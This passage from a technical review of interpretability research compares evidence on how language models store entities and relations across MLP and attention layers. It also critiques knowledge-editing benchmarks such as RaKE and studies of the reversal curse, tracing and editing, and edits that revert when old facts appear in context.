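Chen and colleagues also changed the highest attention scores, which set how much one token reads from another. Weakening these scores lowered the activation of the knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer, while other neurons changed little. They conclude that attention selects the neurons for a query and does not store knowledge. The experiment supports the selecting role but can't exclude storage, because it left the heads' value and output matrices unchanged. What a head writes depends on these matrices, and Elhelo and Geva found the pairs of countries and capitals in them.

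### Diffusion models, where relation words can reach the subject

Masked diffusion language models fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Their attention works in both directions, so relation words that come after the subject can affect the subject's hidden states. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced factual recall in one such model, LLaDA-8B. They masked the subject instead of adding noise, restored states at the subject's tokens, and scaled the indirect effect so that 1 means full recovery. Restoring attention in layer 0 gave 0.24, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 gave 0.78, and restoring both gave 0.94.

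The researchers then limited which tokens the subject tokens could attend to in layer 0. Attention in that layer kept 84% of its effect when the subject tokens could attend only to the relation words, but 21% when they could attend only to each other. In a related test, the researchers used the state at an entity to look up one of four facts about it. After they removed what the relation words had contributed in the first attention layer, the entity could still be identified from the state every time, but the lookup returned the right fact no more often than chance. When they put in a different relation's contribution, the lookup shifted toward that relation.

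In these models, attention brings the relation to the entity, and the early MLP layers use both to look up the fact. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second diffusion model, Dream-7B. A left-to-right model can't combine the two at the subject unless the relation words come first. So where relation information appears in a model depends partly on which tokens can attend to which, not only on what each kind of layer stores.

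### Is there a split between MLP and attention layers?

Thousands of MLP neurons respond to particular relations, and some attention heads have weights that link particular entities to their attributes. This evidence doesn't fit a division in which MLP layers hold entities and attention layers hold relations.

Position and depth separate entity and relation information better. Besides swapping states, Agarwal took the average difference between the states of prompts that differ only in their relation and added it to the model's states. In the middle layers this changed the answer as intended in 62 to 77% of cases, while the equivalent for entities worked in 1 to 25%. In late layers the entity version worked in 43 to 95%. Like the swaps, these interventions can't separate the effects of MLP layers from those of attention layers. Niwa and colleagues found that the late choice of answer depends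 on MLP layers as well as attention, because late MLP layers turn the year in the prompt into a preference for the right object.

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because each study finds knowledge in the kind of component it ranks, whether MLP neurons or attention heads. A fair comparison would select both kinds of component by the same method, remove an equal share of the weights from each, and measure the damage on the same facts. Liu and colleagues come closest in their appendix, but they test only one model and remove equal numbers of neurons rather than equal shares of the weights.

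## What happens when the relation is edited instead of the entity

Wei and colleagues also edited relations. They made each change in two ways, with a prompt that asks for the object and with one that asks for the relation, and checked whether the change carried over to the other kind of prompt. The results differed, and they concluded that models store entities and relations separately.

### The RaKE dataset

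RaKE extends the 21,919 records of CounterFact with prompts whose answer is the relation. Suppose a model has learned that Lyon's twin city is Beirut, and the edit should replace Beirut with Manila. An entity edit makes "Manila" the answer to "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is". A relation edit lowers the probability of "twin city" after "The relation between Lyon and Beirut is" and raises it after "The relation between Lyon and Manila is".

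Each record also has about 13 reworded relation prompts, some of them odd. One is "What is the correlation between Danielle Darrieux and English?", where the intended answer is presumably that English is her mother tongue.

Wei and colleagues reason that both edits should have the same effect because they describe the same new triple. But the two questions are not quite equivalent. Lyon can have several twin cities, so adding Manila doesn't make Beirut wrong, and a relation edit therefore also has to delete the old link. Two entities can also be related in many ways, so a relation prompt has many reasonable answers.

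### What the scores measure

These are the results for ROME and MEMIT, in percent:

| Model and method | Edit | Entity prompts | Reworded entity prompts | Relation prompts | Reworded relation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | Relation | 27.92 | 28.12 | 99.99 | 84.47 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | Relation | 24.15 | 24.63 | 91.36 | 76.24 |
| GPT-J, ROME | Relation | 30.95 | 31.87 | 100.0 | 95.97 |
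| GPT-J, MEMIT | Relation | 18.92 | 19.37 | 100.0 | 88.50 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | Entity | 99.93 | 96.6 | 96.12 | 74.46 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | Entity | 93.88 | 79.6 | 97.28 | 76.01 |
| GPT-J, ROME | Entity | 99.99 | 99.49 | 91.37 | 74.52 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | Entity | 99.87 | 95.08 | 92.36 | 74.20 |

When the edited models are compared with unedited ones, the results no longer suggest that relation edits had a small effect on entity prompts or that entity edits worked on both kinds of prompt.

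Meng and colleagues report that on entity prompts, before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false object a higher probability than the old one in 22.2% of cases, and GPT-J did so in 16.3%. A score of 24.15 after a relation edit with MEMIT therefore means that the edit had almost no effect. ROME raised the score by about 6 points in GPT-2 XL and 15 in GPT-J, but the old object was still more probable on average in both models. The comparison is approximate, because Meng and colleagues used test sets of 7,500 and 2,000 records and Wei and colleagues may have used others. Even so, the finding that relation edits mostly fail to change the object is sound.

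The high scores on relation prompts after entity edits are harder to interpret. The 2024 paper defines its measure as exact accuracy, which requires the model's top answer to be the new one, but its figures match the more lenient success scores in the 2023 preprint. The preprint also reports that after entity edits with ROME on GPT-2 XL, the average gap in probability on relation prompts was only 0.17 points, compared with 86.7 points after relation edits. With a gap that small, the model's top answer can hardly have been the right relation 96% of the time.

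The 96.12 doesn't establish that anything transferred. Neither version gives a score for relation prompts before editing, but the preprint's results for Knowledge Neurons (KN) suggest that it was already high. KN adjusts a few MLP neurons, and Meng and colleagues had found that it couldn't make effective edits. Relation edits with KN left a gap of 0.12 points on relation prompts and still scored 97.52. Entity edits with fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT all scored between 96 and 98 on relation prompts in GPT-2 XL, although ROME changed the entity answers far more than MEND did. If the entity edits were changing the relation answers, these scores should differ more.

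The preprint defines its symbol for the new relation as a paraphrase of the old one, so it is unclear which two relations the success score compares.

The relation edits may also be less successful than they appear, because RaKE does not test whether they spill over to other pairs of entities, a limitation Wei and colleagues acknowledge. ROME's key comes from the subject alone, presumably Lyon in this example, so an edit could make the model answer "twin city" to every question about how Lyon relates to something and still get a perfect score.

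### Why a failed transfer doesn't show separate storage

When ROME makes a relation edit, it searches for a value that leads the model to say "twin city", not "Manila". The entity prompt also contains "Lyon", so the edited value probably affects the model there too, but nothing has made "Manila" a more likely answer. This is a simpler explanation for why a relation edit doesn't reach the entity prompt than the preprint's suggestion that entity and relation knowledge "are stored in different parts of the model". The edit would fail to reach the entity prompt even if a single MLP matrix held everything the model knows about Lyon.

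Edits also fail to transfer between two questions that both ask for an entity. Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME's edits work in one direction only, and Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured how badly they fail in the other. One of their edits makes Paris the capital of England. The reverse question is then "What is the capital of England?", and the edited model should answer "Paris". They also asked yes-or-no questions about the reversed fact. Unlike RaKE, their benchmark has a clear baseline, because they removed every case that the unedited model got right in reverse. These are some of the exact accuracies, in percent:

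| Model and method | Edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 97.99 | 3.56 | 31.88 |
| Llama-3 8B, ROME | 98.69 | 0.24 | 34.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, ROME | 98.12 | 0.26 | 35.72 |
| Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.45 | 0.88 | 30.24 |
| Llama-3 8B, IKE | 97.99 | 51.78 | 76.83 |

AlphaEdit is a newer method related to MEMIT that restricts the weight change to protect other facts. IKE leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact into the prompt with some worked examples. IKE does much better at reversal, so Llama-3 can often reverse a fact that it reads. Weight edits don't put the fact in the prompt for it to read. Xu and colleagues attribute the weight edits' weaker results to the way these models predict each word from the words before it, so an edit changes the probability of B given A but not the probability of A given B.

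*The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports the same problem after ordinary training, where models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". It cites ROME's one-way edits as a sign that models may store associations differently depending on their direction. If so, the split is between directions of recall rather than between entities and relations, since both directions involve the same two entities and the same relation.

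Even the claim about direction is uncertain. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. The researchers conclude that the models know the facts in both directions but have trouble recalling them in reverse. Multiple choice can't quite prove this, because a model could start from each option and recall the fact forwards. The results do show that a model's failure to answer is poor evidence about what it stores.

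Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found that some models do carry edits over to the reverse fact. They trained small transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families, with relations such as husband, wife and son. For half of the families, they left out all facts about mothers and fathers, which a model could infer from the rest. Every model learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could infer the missing ones. Inferring them required enough weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, and even then the outcome varied between runs.

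In the middle layers of a successful model, a matrix M_r could represent each relation r. It gives a score to a pair of hidden states, s for the subject and o for the object:

f_r(s, o) = sᵀM_r o

The score sᵀM_r o, for subject s, relation r and object o, should be 1 if the fact is true and 0 otherwise. Since sᵀM_r o = oᵀM_rᵀs, transposing the matrix for "husband" gives a matrix for "wife", and this worked in practice. Kim and colleagues then edited models to change who a woman's husband was, and checked whether the models also changed who his wife was and who the children's father was. These related facts changed in models with this bilinear structure, but almost never in models without it.

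The preprint's explanation is that relation edits do poorly because the methods change only MLP weights and leave attention alone. Kim and colleagues also changed only MLP weights, but their edits spread to related facts in one model and not in another. Leaving attention alone therefore can't be the whole explanation, even though their models are tiny, their data is unusually clean, and they suspect that attention heads implement the structure they found.

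Wei and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, because none of their methods edits attention weights. Liu and colleagues' RETS doesn't either. Meng and colleagues did try editing attention weights, but to change an object rather than a relation. A proper test would be to make the same relation edits in attention weights and check whether the model's answers to entity prompts change. The premise is also questionable. ROME's relation edits on GPT-2 XL produced a gap of 86.7 points on relation prompts, so editing MLP weights is evidently enough to change which relation the model names.

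To make edits work in both directions in diffusion language models, Guo and colleagues build keys from both sides of the same statement and install them together. They argue that a model may be able to represent the reverse fact even when the reverse question can't reach an edit fitted to only one key.

### Two meanings of relational knowledge

Wei and colleagues present their tracing and editing results as evidence about the same relational knowledge, but the two experiments test different things. In the trace, the model has to use the words "twin city of" to pick out Beirut, whereas in the relation edits, the prompt gives both Lyon and Beirut and the model has to name the relation between them.

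A model could be good at the first task and bad at the second. Most text states relations in passing, and sentences that begin "The relation between Lyon and Beirut is" must be rare. So even if the attention layers in the trace store how to use relation words, there is no particular reason to expect that editing those layers would change how the model names a relation. Connecting the two experiments would require tracing relation prompts, with noise on one of the two entities, and then editing the layers that the trace identifies.

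Wei and colleagues make a much stronger case when they criticize how researchers evaluate edits. If a model now gives Manila as Lyon's twin city but still calls Beirut its twin city when asked about Lyon and Beirut together, the edit has changed one answer and left the rest of the fact in place. Even among relation prompts, rewording the question cut ROME's effect from 86.7 points to 15.2. Entity edits also weakened, though much less. This matters to anyone who wants to correct what a model believes, wherever the model stores its facts.

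This result also weakens the case that MLP layers store facts. Meng and colleagues treated ROME's success as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. If the edit leaves much of the fact unchanged, it may be adding a new response to one kind of question instead of rewriting the stored fact.

### Does location show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one through the MLP layers, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. Their measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieved:

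(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Edit success, which is based on the probability of the new object, was not higher at layers where a fact had a strong tracing effect, though it should be if tracing shows where the fact is stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

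The 0.1 points understate how much tracing helps, because ROME averaged more than 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures and with tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points even though there was more variance left to explain.

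Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. So an edit can succeed at a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact. ROME's results therefore don't prove that MLP layers store facts or, where it fails to transfer, that relations are stored elsewhere. But Hase and colleagues added noise only to subjects and edited only MLP layers, so nobody has checked whether relation traces predict the success of relation edits.

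*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares tracing results with edit success across the layers of two newer models. The correlation was .98 in LLaDA but only .33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an even clearer failure, though for truthfulness rather than single facts. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to those heads' outputs. Doing the same to 16 random heads had little effect, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

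Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimized for the task. Editing the chosen heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers, but editing random heads often worked just as well. When they edited one head at a time, 5 of 24 randomly drawn heads were each enough on their own. The original difference between chosen and random heads came from the weak editing method. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and a single fact may be harder to change by editing an arbitrary part of the model. But the result is another reason to be wary of Meng and colleagues' comparison of MLP and attention edits.

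Finally, an edited model can pass every standard test and still give the old answer in some contexts. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, the edited model correctly names the new US president, but after the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" it names Biden again. When they put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to that answer in 55% of cases edited with ROME, 53% with MEMIT and 73% with AlphaEdit. These rates are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had already shown it.

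Xie and colleagues traced the return of the old answer to late attention layers. At the last token, the output of some of these layers favored the old answer more than their input did, while MLP layers did the opposite. They also found directions in the output matrices of certain heads that encode the old answer, and concluded that these heads hold the original knowledge. This would fit the view that attention stores part of a fact and that MLP edits miss it, but the heads could also be copying the old answer from the prompt, since all of the added texts name or describe it. The directions are consistent with both explanations, because a head that copies "Biden" also needs weights that can write "Biden". Distinguishing them would require a context that brings the old answer back without mentioning it.
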